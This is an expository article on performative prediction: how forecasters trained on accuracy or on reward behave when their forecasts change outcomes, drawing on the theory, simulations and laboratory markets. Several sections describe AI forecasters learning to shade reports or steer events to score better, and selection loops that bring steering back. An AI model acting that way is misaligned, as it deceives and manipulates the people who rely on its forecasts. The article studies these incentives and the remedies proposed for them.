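# Agents trained to predict and agents trained on reward when their outputs shape what they observe

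## Two ways to train an agent, and a world that reacts

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its outputs in response to a signal, such as prediction error or reward. A prediction-trained agent learns only from the error between its forecast and what then happened. An outcome-trained agent learns from the reward its own actions brought, such as profit, points or a win. Supervised learning, which fits a model to recorded data, usually produces prediction-trained agents. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favor those that brought more reward, produces outcome-trained agents.

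Many textbook problems concern a quantity that the agent cannot affect. The weather is the usual example. Assenza, Bao and colleagues (2014) remark in *Experiments on Expectations in Macroeconomics and Finance*, their survey of laboratory work on how people form expectations, that a forecast of rain has no effect on the chance of rain. But a published forecast of prices, traffic or an election changes what people do, which in turn changes the outcome being forecast. The agent then learns from data it helped to make. If many agents act in one world, each also learns from data that the others have shaped, and the choice of training signal can affect where the group ends up, how quickly it gets there, and whether it settles.

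In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the formal reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true when people react to it. Let the outcome be y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the published forecast and R is the world's response to it. Suppose both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous. Then the graph of R runs from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point y = ŷ, so the forecast comes true even though people acted on it. This proves that such a forecast exists, but it doesn't provide a method for finding one or settle whether ordinary learning leads to one.

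### A traffic forecast that drivers act on

Suppose a navigation service publishes the delay it expects on a bridge every morning. Drivers take the bridge if the forecast is five minutes and the tunnel if it is forty, so the lower the forecast, the more traffic the bridge gets. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which an accident partly blocks the main road at the end of a concert. A small country road looks faster on the app, and so many drivers take it that it stops being the faster way home.

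The service's engineers could train the program on prediction error. Each evening they would compare the morning's forecast with the delay that road sensors measured, and adjust the model to shrink the squared difference, regardless of whether anyone got to work sooner. Or they could train it on outcomes, for example with the city paying the service for every minute cut from the delay on the bridge. The program would then try different numbers on the display and move toward those that earned more, even if they were false. If a false "forty minutes" kept the bridge clear, the program would learn to display it.

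Feedback is the effect of the agents' outputs on the quantity they later observe. It is negative when higher forecasts lower that quantity, as on the bridge, and positive when higher forecasts raise it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a video platform as an example of positive feedback. When the model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it.

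### Retraining, stable points and optimal points

Machine learning theory mostly assumed that a model does not affect its data until *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. The paper's central device is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that arrive once a model with parameters θ is in use. The map covers any way a model might change its data, from drivers switching roads to loan applicants tidying up their accounts. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D, where the loss is the engineers' chosen measure of error.

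Many organisations already practise what the theory calls repeated retraining. They fit a model to the latest data, deploy it, collect the data it has changed, and fit again:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ(now)))

A performatively stable point is a model at which this loop stops, because the model is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

θ(stable) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ(stable)))

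A performatively optimal point is the model with the lowest loss once its own effect on the data counts:

θ(optimal) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

In the stable condition, the data stay fixed as θ varies, while in the optimal condition they change with θ. With several agents, the counterpart of the optimal point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no agent would gain by changing only its own, once the effect of that change on the world is included.

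It is easy to check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, fitting a new model to those data, and seeing whether the new one does better on them. Optimality can't be checked this way, because data gathered under one model don't show what would have happened under another. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that finding the optimum may require exploring the entire map from models to the data they produce. That effort can be worthwhile, because the optimum never has a higher loss than a stable point, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

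Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the world reacts weakly enough and the loss is well behaved. When the model changes, the data shift by at most ε times as much, where ε is the sensitivity. Refitting to the shifted data then changes the model by at most β/γ times the size of that shift, where β bounds how fast the slope of the loss changes and γ is the loss's least curvature. Each round of retraining therefore changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the round before. If εβ/γ is below 1, the changes keep shrinking and the models converge to a single point.

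Retraining breaks down when the world reacts abruptly to predictions. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall an example in which any forecast above ½ makes the outcome 0 and any other forecast makes it 1. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. Similar jumps occur in real cases, such as Wisconsin, where public schools step in when a pupil's predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Even where a single stable model exists, it can be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), cited by Farina and Perdomo, proved that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, the problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

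Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by using a weaker requirement. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss comes to match that of the best single model picked in hindsight on the same data. An even mixture of all the models such a learner has deployed is stable, however the world reacts. In the example with the jump, a forecaster that spends half its days at ½ and half slightly above ½ sees equal numbers of ones and zeros, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on those data. This result is more general, but it only guarantees that the mixture is stable, and the model in use from day to day may keep changing.

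### One loss, two derivatives

Most models learn by small steps and seldom refit from scratch. Each step follows the gradient, the set of derivatives that gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. If the data depend on the model, θ affects the loss by two routes. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, separate them by writing L(θ₁, θ₂) for the loss of model θ₁ on the data that model θ₂ produces. The full gradient is then a sum:

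∇L = ∇₁L + ∇₂L

The term ∇₁L is the change in loss from fitting the present data better or worse, and ∇₂L is the change in loss from altering the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a parallel distinction between learning and steering. A stop-gradient update uses only ∇₁L. It treats the observed data as fixed and ignores the model's effect on them, so it can stop only where the model already fits the data it gives rise to. An update on the full sum, ∇₁L + ∇₂L, stops where no small change to the model lowers the loss, even counting that change's effect on the data.

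Ordinary supervised training drops ∇₂L by default, because the measured delay on the bridge enters the calculation as a constant, whose derivative is zero. Treutlein and Hudson's *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows how easily the missing term returns, even when the score is the same. A program that differentiates its score on the outcome that actually occurred follows the stop-gradient. But a program that tries various forecasts and reinforces those that scored well, as reinforcement learning does, moves toward the optimal point. This is because the average score it increases includes the forecast's effect on the outcome. An agent that learns by trial and error from its own accuracy therefore belongs with the outcome-trained agents in the respect that matters most here, even if it only makes forecasts.

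Engineers might compare several training procedures and keep the one that accumulated the least error during deployment. Treutlein and Hudson point out that this search favours procedures that steer the outcome, so it can reintroduce steering even if the engineers meant every update to be a stop-gradient. Whether a system is "only trained to predict" therefore depends on the whole process that produced it.

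In an example from Izzo and colleagues, the two derivatives lead to different solutions. The loss is z × θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the average of z is a₁θ + a₀. With a₁ = 2 and a₀ = 1, a stop-gradient learner, which treats the average of z as fixed, stops where that average is zero. This stable point is θ = −0.5, where the average loss is 0. When the model's effect on z is included, the average loss is 2θ² + θ, which reaches its minimum of −0.125 at θ = −0.25. Full retraining reaches neither point and instead jumps between −1 and 1 indefinitely.

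### The slope and the step size

The simplest group model replaces the distribution map with a straight line. Some number of agents each forecast a quantity, and the outcome, apart from noise, is

y = a + b × (average forecast)

The slope b gives the sign and strength of the feedback. If all agents forecast f* and f* comes true, then f* = a + bf*, so f* = a/(1 − b). When y is a price, economists call this the rational expectations equilibrium, the price at which forecasts are correct on average, given the actions they cause.

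Forecasts that miss f* by d produce an outcome that misses it by bd. If every agent retrains fully, each adopts that outcome as its next forecast, so each round multiplies the deviation by b. The deviation shrinks to zero only if b lies between −1 and 1. This is a special case of the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues. For squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of b, so their condition εβ/γ < 1 reduces to |b| < 1.

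Now let the agents move only a fraction α of the way from their old forecast to the latest outcome. This fraction is the learning rate. The new deviation is (1 − α)d + αbd, so each round multiplies the deviation by

1 − α(1 − b)

The deviation shrinks only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires b < 1 and α < 2/(1 − b). The runs below are noise-free, with f* = 20 and a starting forecast of 21.

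| Response of the world | α | Multiplier | Forecasts over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 30 − 0.5f | 1 | −0.5 | 21, 19.5, 20.25, 19.88, 20.06 |
| y = 80 − 3f | 1 | −3 | 21, 17, 29, −7, 101 |
| y = 80 − 3f | 0.5 | −1 | 21, 19, 21, 19, 21 |
| y = 80 − 3f | 0.4 | −0.6 | 21, 19.4, 20.36, 19.78, 20.13 |
| y = −10 + 1.5f | 1 | 1.5 | 21, 21.5, 22.25, 23.38, 25.06 |
| y = −10 + 1.5f | 0.1 | 1.05 | 21, 21.05, 21.10, 21.16, 21.22 |

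When b = −3, the latest outcome is always on the opposite side of f* from the forecast, so a step toward the outcome goes in the right direction and can fail only by overshooting. If the learning rate α is below 0.5, any overshoot is small enough that the forecast still converges to f*. When b = 1.5, the outcome is on the same side of f* as the forecast but further out, so every step toward the outcome moves the forecast away from f*. A smaller learning rate only slows this divergence. At α = 0.1, the forecast still passes 150 within a hundred rounds.

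The sensitivity ε in the general theorem is a distance and has no sign, so the theorem cannot separate these two cases. Treutlein and Hudson separate them for curved responses. Near a fixed point, full retraining converges if the slope there is between −1 and 1, whereas sufficiently small gradient steps need only a slope below 1. A bounded quantity such as a probability cannot grow or shrink without limit. If a continuous curve crosses the diagonal of the unit square with a slope above 1, it must meet the diagonal again on each side. A learner that takes small steps and leaves the steep crossing ends up at one of these other points, depending on where it started.

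The sign of the feedback can matter even when the feedback is not extreme. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports on laboratory markets with each sign. Kirchkamp's slides, *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets”*, show both price laws. In the negative-feedback market the price was 20/21 × (123 − average forecast), and in the positive-feedback market it was 20/21 × (3 + average forecast), each with some noise. The slopes are about −0.95 and +0.95, and f* is 60 in both. Mechanical agents that retrain fully would remove about 5% of the deviation per round in either market. Agents that move halfway would multiply the deviation by about 0.02 each round under the negative slope and by about 0.98 under the positive one. They would be almost exactly right after one round under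 the negative slope, but would need 29 rounds to halve their error under the positive one.

### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to markets, games and pricing software: where the group of agents settles, how fast it gets there, and whether each agent accounts for its own influence.

In the bridge example, changing the training signal can change where training settles. If the delay follows y = 80 − 3f, training on error in small steps ends with the forecast and the delay both at 20 minutes. The service that earns money for cutting the delay would learn to display about 27 minutes, the forecast at which the delay reaches zero. Differences in how fast training settles are harder to attribute to the signal, since the learning rate and the sign of the feedback affect speed under any signal. A clean comparison of training signals has to keep both fixed, along with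 the number of agents.

Suppose N agents share the straight-line world, and agent i has the loss ½(fᵢ − y)². With y held fixed, as in the stop-gradient, the derivative is fᵢ − y. But the agent's forecast makes up 1/N of the average, so a unit change in it changes y by b/N, and the full derivative is (1 − b/N)(fᵢ − y). With one forecaster and b = 1.5, the factor 1 − b/N is −0.5. The full gradient therefore moves the forecast away from the latest outcome and back toward f*, and small steps succeed where the stop-gradient fails. With two identical forecasters, the factor is 0.25, and both forecasts move toward the latest outcome and away from f*, even though each agent's gradient correctly includes its own influence. With a thousand forecasters, the factor is 0.9985, and the two gradients are nearly the same.

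Price-taking, which means acting as if one's own choice did not move the price, is therefore a good approximation when there are many agents and a poor one when there are only two or three. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same point about traffic, where a service with millions of drivers can shape the flow more than a competitor with fewer users can. Accuracy is also a special case, because in this model the error is zero at f* whichever derivative an agent follows. Under a reward such as profit, accounting for its own influence can change where an agent ends up as well as how it gets there.

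Some of the evidence comes from people and prompted language models, which nobody trained in this sense. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, people receive money for accurate forecasts while a computer trades or produces for them. In a learning-to-optimize experiment, people choose the quantities and receive their profit. Assenza and colleagues explain that experimenters pay for accuracy so that participants have no incentive to use their market power to manipulate the price. This resembles a stop-gradient, but it works through people's reasons for acting, and they can still think about how their forecasts affect the price. A language model prompted to forecast well or to maximise profit is in a similar position. Its parameters stay the same from round to round, and it sees earlier rounds only as text in its prompt. People and prompted models are therefore analogues of trained agents, and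 they are informative to the extent that payment or instructions affect behaviour the way training would.

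## A forecaster whose forecast changes the odds

An agent that forecasts a delay or a price can get its error down to zero, apart from noise, and then has nothing to gain from changing the outcome. But an agent that forecasts a yes-or-no event loses points even when it correctly gives the event a 57% chance, because the event either happens or doesn't. It loses fewer points on events that are nearly certain. If its forecast affects the event's probability, it can improve its score by making the event more predictable, even if the forecast becomes slightly wrong.

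Suppose a program publishes the probability p that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and people are more willing to give to a campaign that looks likely to succeed. The true chance of success is q = 0.4 + 0.3p. An accurate forecast must equal the chance of success that results from publishing it, so it is a fixed point of this function. Solving p = 0.4 + 0.3p gives p = 4/7, or about 0.571.

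The program's loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. On average it comes to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

(p − q)² measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, which is largest at q = ½ and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecast does not affect q, then q(1 − q) is constant and the program does best by reporting p = q. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability earns the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

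When q depends on p, the program can trade some accuracy for less uncertainty. Putting q = 0.4 + 0.3p into the formula gives an expected loss of

0.4 − 0.5p + 0.4p²

which is lowest at p = 0.625. The true chance is then 0.5875, so the program overstates it by almost four percentage points. Compared with the honest forecast, the inaccuracy costs 0.0014 and the more lopsided odds save 0.0026.

A stop-gradient update follows the derivative 2(p − q) and settles at 0.571, the honest forecast, while trial and error using the realized score settles at 0.625.

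The gain in this example is tiny, but the distortion can be much larger if the campaign starts from better odds. With q = 0.55 + 0.3p, the honest forecast is 0.786 and the best-scoring forecast is 1, so the program announces certain success for a campaign that succeeds 85% of the time.

### Why another scoring rule rarely helps

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that no strictly proper scoring rule always avoids this problem. For any such rule and any forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, they construct a world where that forecast is the only fixed point but another report scores better. The forecast's influence in these worlds is weak enough that repeated retraining would converge.

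Such worlds are not unusual. At an honest forecast q, the expected Brier loss has slope s(1 − 2q), where s is the rate at which the outcome's probability changes with the forecast. The slope is zero only if the probability doesn't respond to the forecast at that point or if q is exactly ½. Otherwise, a small lie in the right direction lowers the expected loss. Oesterheld and colleagues proved more generally that, for smooth responses that vary at random, with probability one no report that gives every outcome some chance is both honest and best-scoring.

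They also bounded the gap between the forecast and the true chance. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no event, the gap is at most half the slope of the response. The campaign with the better odds reaches this limit, with a slope of 0.3 and a gap of 0.15. In simulations with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear worlds and solved 948 of them within the time limit. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the truth was 0.100, measured as the square root of the sum of squared gaps across the five probabilities. These worlds let the forecast move the odds freely, so this average is weak evidence about forecasters with an ordinary amount of influence.

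A specially designed score can shrink the gap for yes-or-no events. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper scores can reward manipulation and that a simple class of scoring rules avoids this in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if the response has a known maximum slope, some proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. But under such a rule, the reward for accuracy must vary enormously with the probability being forecast. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds but only a few cents near one half, and a model trained on that score might be poor at forecasting even chances. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. Some error always remains, and when the forecast's influence is weak, the error grows at least in proportion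 to that influence.

### Several honest forecasts, or none

The more promising repair is to change the update but keep the score. Treutlein and Hudson proved that under a strictly proper score, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of stop-gradient training, so this training can converge only to an honest forecast. They argue that a forecaster trained this way is preferable because its reports match what it expects to happen, which makes them useful for decisions, and because it doesn't select among honest forecasts in pursuit of some goal.

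Something still has to determine which honest forecast it gives. Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run while readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If it announces probability p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the published forecast is 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual probability matches it. Near 60%, a small change in the forecast moves the actual probability further in the same direction, so a learner that takes small stop-gradient steps ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The learner's arbitrary starting point therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive, although the forecast is honest in both cases.

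In this example, optimizing the expected Brier score leads to forecasting a run with 100% certainty. That forecast produces a run 94.6% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for either of the honest forecasts, 10% and 90%. Stop-gradient training removes the reward for causing the run, but it does not protect against starting on the wrong side of 60%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about purely predictive AI, which could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide. It adds that a system maximizing its long-term accuracy might have an incentive to make the world more predictable.

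In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose taking this choice away from the predictor. The predictor instead estimates what would happen if a given forecast were published. For the crowdfunding campaign, the answer is 0.4 + 0.3p for each forecast p, and there is a single right answer for each p however many fixed points exist. Separate code then chooses a self-consistent forecast to publish, using criteria that people can inspect. If there is none, the code can choose a forecast close to the probability that would result from publishing it. The choice between a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run then becomes an explicit policy decision, though somebody still has to write good criteria for it.

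*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a case in which no single forecast can be accurate. If a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above one half, policymakers impose social distancing and few cases follow. Otherwise they do nothing and cases multiply, so any single probability is wrong. But a pair of conditional forecasts, "many cases without distancing, few with it", is right whatever the policymakers do.

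This works because the forecast affects the cases only through the policy, so it has no further effect once the policy is fixed. Boeken and colleagues proved that if we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. Such a route would stay open if the forecast also changed private behaviour, for example by alarming people into staying at home.

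### How influence dilutes with numbers

Now suppose that n programs forecast the campaign's success and people react to the average, so q = 0.4 + 0.3 × (average forecast). Each program minimises its own expected Brier loss and takes the other forecasts as given. Its forecast moves q by only 0.3/n per unit, and setting the derivative of its loss to zero, with all forecasts equal, gives

p = (0.8 − 0.3/n) / (1.4 − 0.6/n)

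| Number of forecasters | Forecast | True chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.5875 | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 0.591 | 0.577 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.575 | 0.572 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.5717 | 0.5715 | 0.0002 |

The gap falls slightly faster than 1/n because each forecaster has less influence and its forecast is also nearer to one half, where it gains less from steering. Treutlein and Hudson proved a similar general result for a simplified prediction market, in which the published forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. In equilibrium, a trader's error is at most proportional to its weight. If one trader holds most of the capital, the small traders still forecast the event accurately, but the market's average can be quite inaccurate.

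The dilution occurs only if each program's training accounts for its own influence alone. Suppose the n programs are copies of one model with shared weights, and training improves their pooled score. Changing a weight then moves all n forecasts together, so q moves by the full 0.3 per unit of change in the forecast. The pooled score is again best at a forecast of 0.625, whether there are two copies or a million. Separate models reach the same forecast if each is trained on the whole group's score. A company that serves one model to a thousand newspapers is therefore training something closer to a single forecaster than to a thousand, unless it uses a stop-gradient.

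### An outer loop brings steering back

Experiments support Treutlein and Hudson's warning that a search over training procedures can reintroduce steering. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how such a loop affects learners whose own updates give no credit for changing the data.

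In one of their tests, a small supervised task, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. On any single step, the best prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying on the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss on the first number but removes the second number's variance from the expected loss on the next step, so a learner that kept doing it would gain if that variance were large enough.

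Learners trained only with gradient updates kept to the intended solution. Under population-based training, which used the same loss and gradient updates, learners often predicted above 0.5 even though this raised their immediate loss, particularly in large populations with short intervals between selections. The gradient updates never pushed learners towards these predictions, but learners that happened to make them then had an easier environment to predict and lower losses, so the outer loop copied them.

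Krueger and colleagues ran a parallel test with a reward learner that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The learner is trained only on its current reward, so it should defect, and it did when there was no outer loop. When the researchers added population-based training as an outer loop, learners often cooperated. To find out why, they replaced it with an outer loop that directly optimized the sum of rewards over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only if the interval was longer than one step, which supports the explanation that the outer loop responds to delayed benefits that the inner learner's training leaves out.

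That can't be the full explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. The researchers suspected that a correlation made cooperation look good. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it is collecting the benefit of that earlier move. They tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. Q-learning had no outer loop and still ignored future rewards, but 10 of 30 runs ended up mostly cooperating. These runs needed a favourable start, with one bad experience of defecting in memory and an initial state of cooperation. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

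A larger simulation modelled a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a reader would click on, and its predictions determined which article appeared at the top. Showing a reader an article raised that reader type's interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The network could therefore become more accurate either by learning about its readers or by ending up with readers who were easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 trials with population-based training, which selected networks for accuracy, to 20 without it. Selection made the networks accurate sooner and made the readers' interests drift faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster and typically ended up as a single type.

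Some of that drift is built into the simulation and would have happened anyway, so it is more informative to compare networks of equal accuracy. Among networks that were right more than 60% of the time, those under selection shifted their readers more than those without it. Among less accurate networks, those under selection shifted their readers less. Selection seems to favour steering readers only once the networks are fairly good at the task.

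The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so when one learner makes its copy easier to predict, the next learner there benefits. In both small tests, swapping reduced steering to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Every Q-learning run passed. In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift. The copies of the site had developed different readerships by then, and the researchers think swapping is unsuitable when the best behaviour differs between copies.

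### Scoring forecasters against each other

Context swapping gives the benefit of steering to a rival. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) instead cancels the benefit by rewarding each forecaster with its own score minus the average score of its rivals. In the crowdfunding example with two programs, both losses contain the same uncertainty term, q(1 − q), which the subtraction removes. Each program's loss becomes (own forecast − q)² − (rival's forecast − q)², and in equilibrium both report the honest forecast, 0.571.

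Hudson's theorems concern the conditional forecasts that Boeken and colleagues recommend, which give the forecaster another way to steer what happens. In an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm (2010), a decision-maker wants a certain outcome. Action A produces it about half the time and action B a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports honestly, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected score is log 0.5, about −0.69. If it claims that A works only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to about −0.56. Nobody takes action A, so the false forecast is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets the decision-maker reliably identify and take the best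 action.

With two or more forecasters in zero-sum competition, Hudson proved that one can. In every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action, and every forecast about that action is honest. The theorem has conditions:

- All the forecasters know the true probabilities.
- The decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast it received. With exactly two forecasters, the average forecast also works if the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition.
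- Honesty about the actions not taken is costless but brings no reward. A different decision rule makes it strictly better to be honest about them as well, but slight noise in the forecasts then leads that rule to pick actions at random.

Hudson also proved that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes the same and all forecasters the same, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Such incentives for honesty are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

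The requirement of shared knowledge is the most restrictive. In the companion post *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson describes a rival that has no information and rates all outcomes equally likely. Its score is the same whatever happens, so subtracting it leaves the incentive to steer in place. In the crowdfunding example, if the rival always reports 0.5, the informed program's best report is still 0.571, but the true chance is now 0.561.

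Two copies of one model would have equal knowledge, but according to the post, using them works only if each copy treats its own report as the only one it controls. If a copy reasons that the other will report the same thing, their scores always cancel and it has no reason to prefer one report over another. Hudson found no solution for forecasters with private information. On the project's funding page, Manifund's *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, Hudson doubts that one exists without unrealistic assumptions.

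Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training gradient pass through the decision-maker's choice. Models trained on their own score became the most accurate about the chosen action, because they pushed the decision-maker toward actions with predictable outcomes. But their forecasts across all actions got worse, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped growing. Zero-sum training avoided both problems.

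A further experiment started with models that had already learned to steer and compared zero-sum training with a stop-gradient through the choice of action. Zero-sum training against an identical copy of the model did no better than the stop-gradient, which is unsurprising because the two gradients are nearly the same. Another version of zero-sum training, which randomly switched off parts of the network to get two differing forecasts from one model, removed steering faster and more completely. Hudson suggests that this version led the models to try a wider range of actions. If so, the extra benefit came from exploration and not from the zero-sum score.

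Boeken and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't require a rival forecaster. They score the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the distance between its forecast and the true distribution, which leaves out the event's own uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the forecast probability and q the true probability given that forecast, and suppose that two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, follow the same forecast. The average of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is then exactly (p − q)². This is lowest at a fixed point, where p = q, even if the forecaster takes all of its influence into account. Because the method needs two outcomes under the same forecast, it suits a hospital that gives many similar patients the same risk estimate, but not an election, which happens once.

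### Language models trained on forecasting scores

Developers already train language models on proper scores. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five such scores as rewards for forecasts of real yes-or-no events. In theory, all five reward the same honest answer, but the trained models differed in how well their stated probabilities matched actual frequencies and in the structure of their errors, though less in overall accuracy. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

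The events had already been resolved, so the forecasts couldn't change them and the experiment doesn't test for steering. It does show that the choice among proper scores affects a language model even without feedback. If forecasts on open questions were published before the answers were known, and people reacted to the forecasts, a similar reward would favour the equivalent of 0.625 in the crowdfunding example.

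It is disputed whether training on past events keeps a model honest once its forecasts influence what happens. Treutlein and Hudson argue that it might, because steering events doesn't improve the model's score on data it cannot affect, so it may never learn to steer. Hudson's later paper describes how this could fail if the model instead learns to search for whatever answer will score best. On historical data that is the honest answer, but the model might keep searching after deployment, when a different answer scores better. Both accounts fit the same training record, so only the model's behaviour on events it can influence would distinguish them.

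Bengio and colleagues would forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of deployment. Their rule covers both the gradient and the choice among saved versions of a model, so developers may not choose a version based on errors measured after release. That would close the route that Krueger and colleagues found through the outer loop. Developers may add outcomes observed after release to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records of what happened. The safety argument covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it holds when several interact.

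## Producers in a market where high forecasts lower the price

Farmers decide how much to plant months before they know what the crop will sell for. If most of them expect a high price, they plant a lot, and the large harvest pushes the price down. Economists call this a cobweb market, a standard example of negative feedback. It is useful for comparing training signals because each producer can submit either a forecast or a quantity, and an experimenter can pay it for either accuracy or profit.

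Bao, Duffy and Hommes (2013), in *Learning, forecasting and optimizing*, tried several of these combinations on 198 people, mostly students at the University of Amsterdam. Each market had six firms and ran for 50 periods. A firm that makes q units has costs of 3q², so at price p its profit is pq − 3q². The price follows from the total quantity on sale:

p = (20/21) × (63 − total quantity) + noise

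The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A firm that expects the price f, and takes it as given, earns most by making f/6 units. If all six firms do this, the total quantity equals the average forecast, and the law becomes

p = (20/21) × (63 − average forecast) + noise

The slope is about −0.95, as in the negative-feedback market of Heemeijer and colleagues. The rational expectations equilibrium price is 30.73. At that price each firm makes 5.12 units and earns a profit of 78.7 points per period.

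Participants knew that buyers want less when the price is higher, and that the price balances supply and demand. They didn't know the formula, the number of firms or what the other firms chose. They saw past prices and their own past decisions and earnings on their screens.

One pay scheme rewarded accuracy and the other rewarded profit. Accuracy pay was 1,300 points minus 1300/49 times the squared forecast error, or zero if the error exceeded 7. Profit pay was 1,200 points plus the firm's profit. Someone who always played the equilibrium would earn about 1,275 points per period under either scheme. Participants received one euro for every 2,600 points.

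### How long the markets took to settle

Bao and colleagues count a market as converged from the first period after which its price stays within 5 of 30.73 until the end. They assign a count of 50 to a market that never converges.

| Who runs each firm | What they choose | Pay | Periods to converge, by market | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Forecast; a computer produces f/6 | Accuracy | 1, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |
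| Producer | Quantity | Profit | 4, 11, 12, 13, 17, 28, 33 | 13 |
| One person with both jobs | Forecast and quantity | Half accuracy, half profit | 3, 35, and five that never converged | 50 |
| Team of two | One forecasts, the other sees the forecast and chooses the quantity | Half accuracy, half profit | 6, 10, 10, 13, 25, 36 | 11.5 |
| Forecaster paid by profit | Forecast; a computer produces f/6 | Profit | 4, 31, 33 | 31 |

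The forecasters paid for accuracy settled fastest, and a simple learning rule accounts for their speed. An adaptive rule, which moves the forecast toward the latest price at a fixed learning rate, best described 16 of these 24 people. *Learning, Forecasting and Optimizing* (Bao, Duffy and Hommes, 2011), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, lists the individual estimates of this rate, and their median is 0.78. With a slope of −0.95, that learning rate multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by about −0.52 each period. A group whose first forecasts were off by 15 would therefore bring the price within 5 of equilibrium in period 3.

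People can also reason their way to the equilibrium, which a program that only adjusts to its errors cannot do. Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, told forecasters the rule that determined the price in a similar market. Some predicted in small groups, and others each had a market to themselves, where their own forecast set the price. The forecasts looked like a mixture of gradual adjustment and deliberate reasoning. One participant said afterwards that it was enough to solve the linear equation and submit the same number every time.

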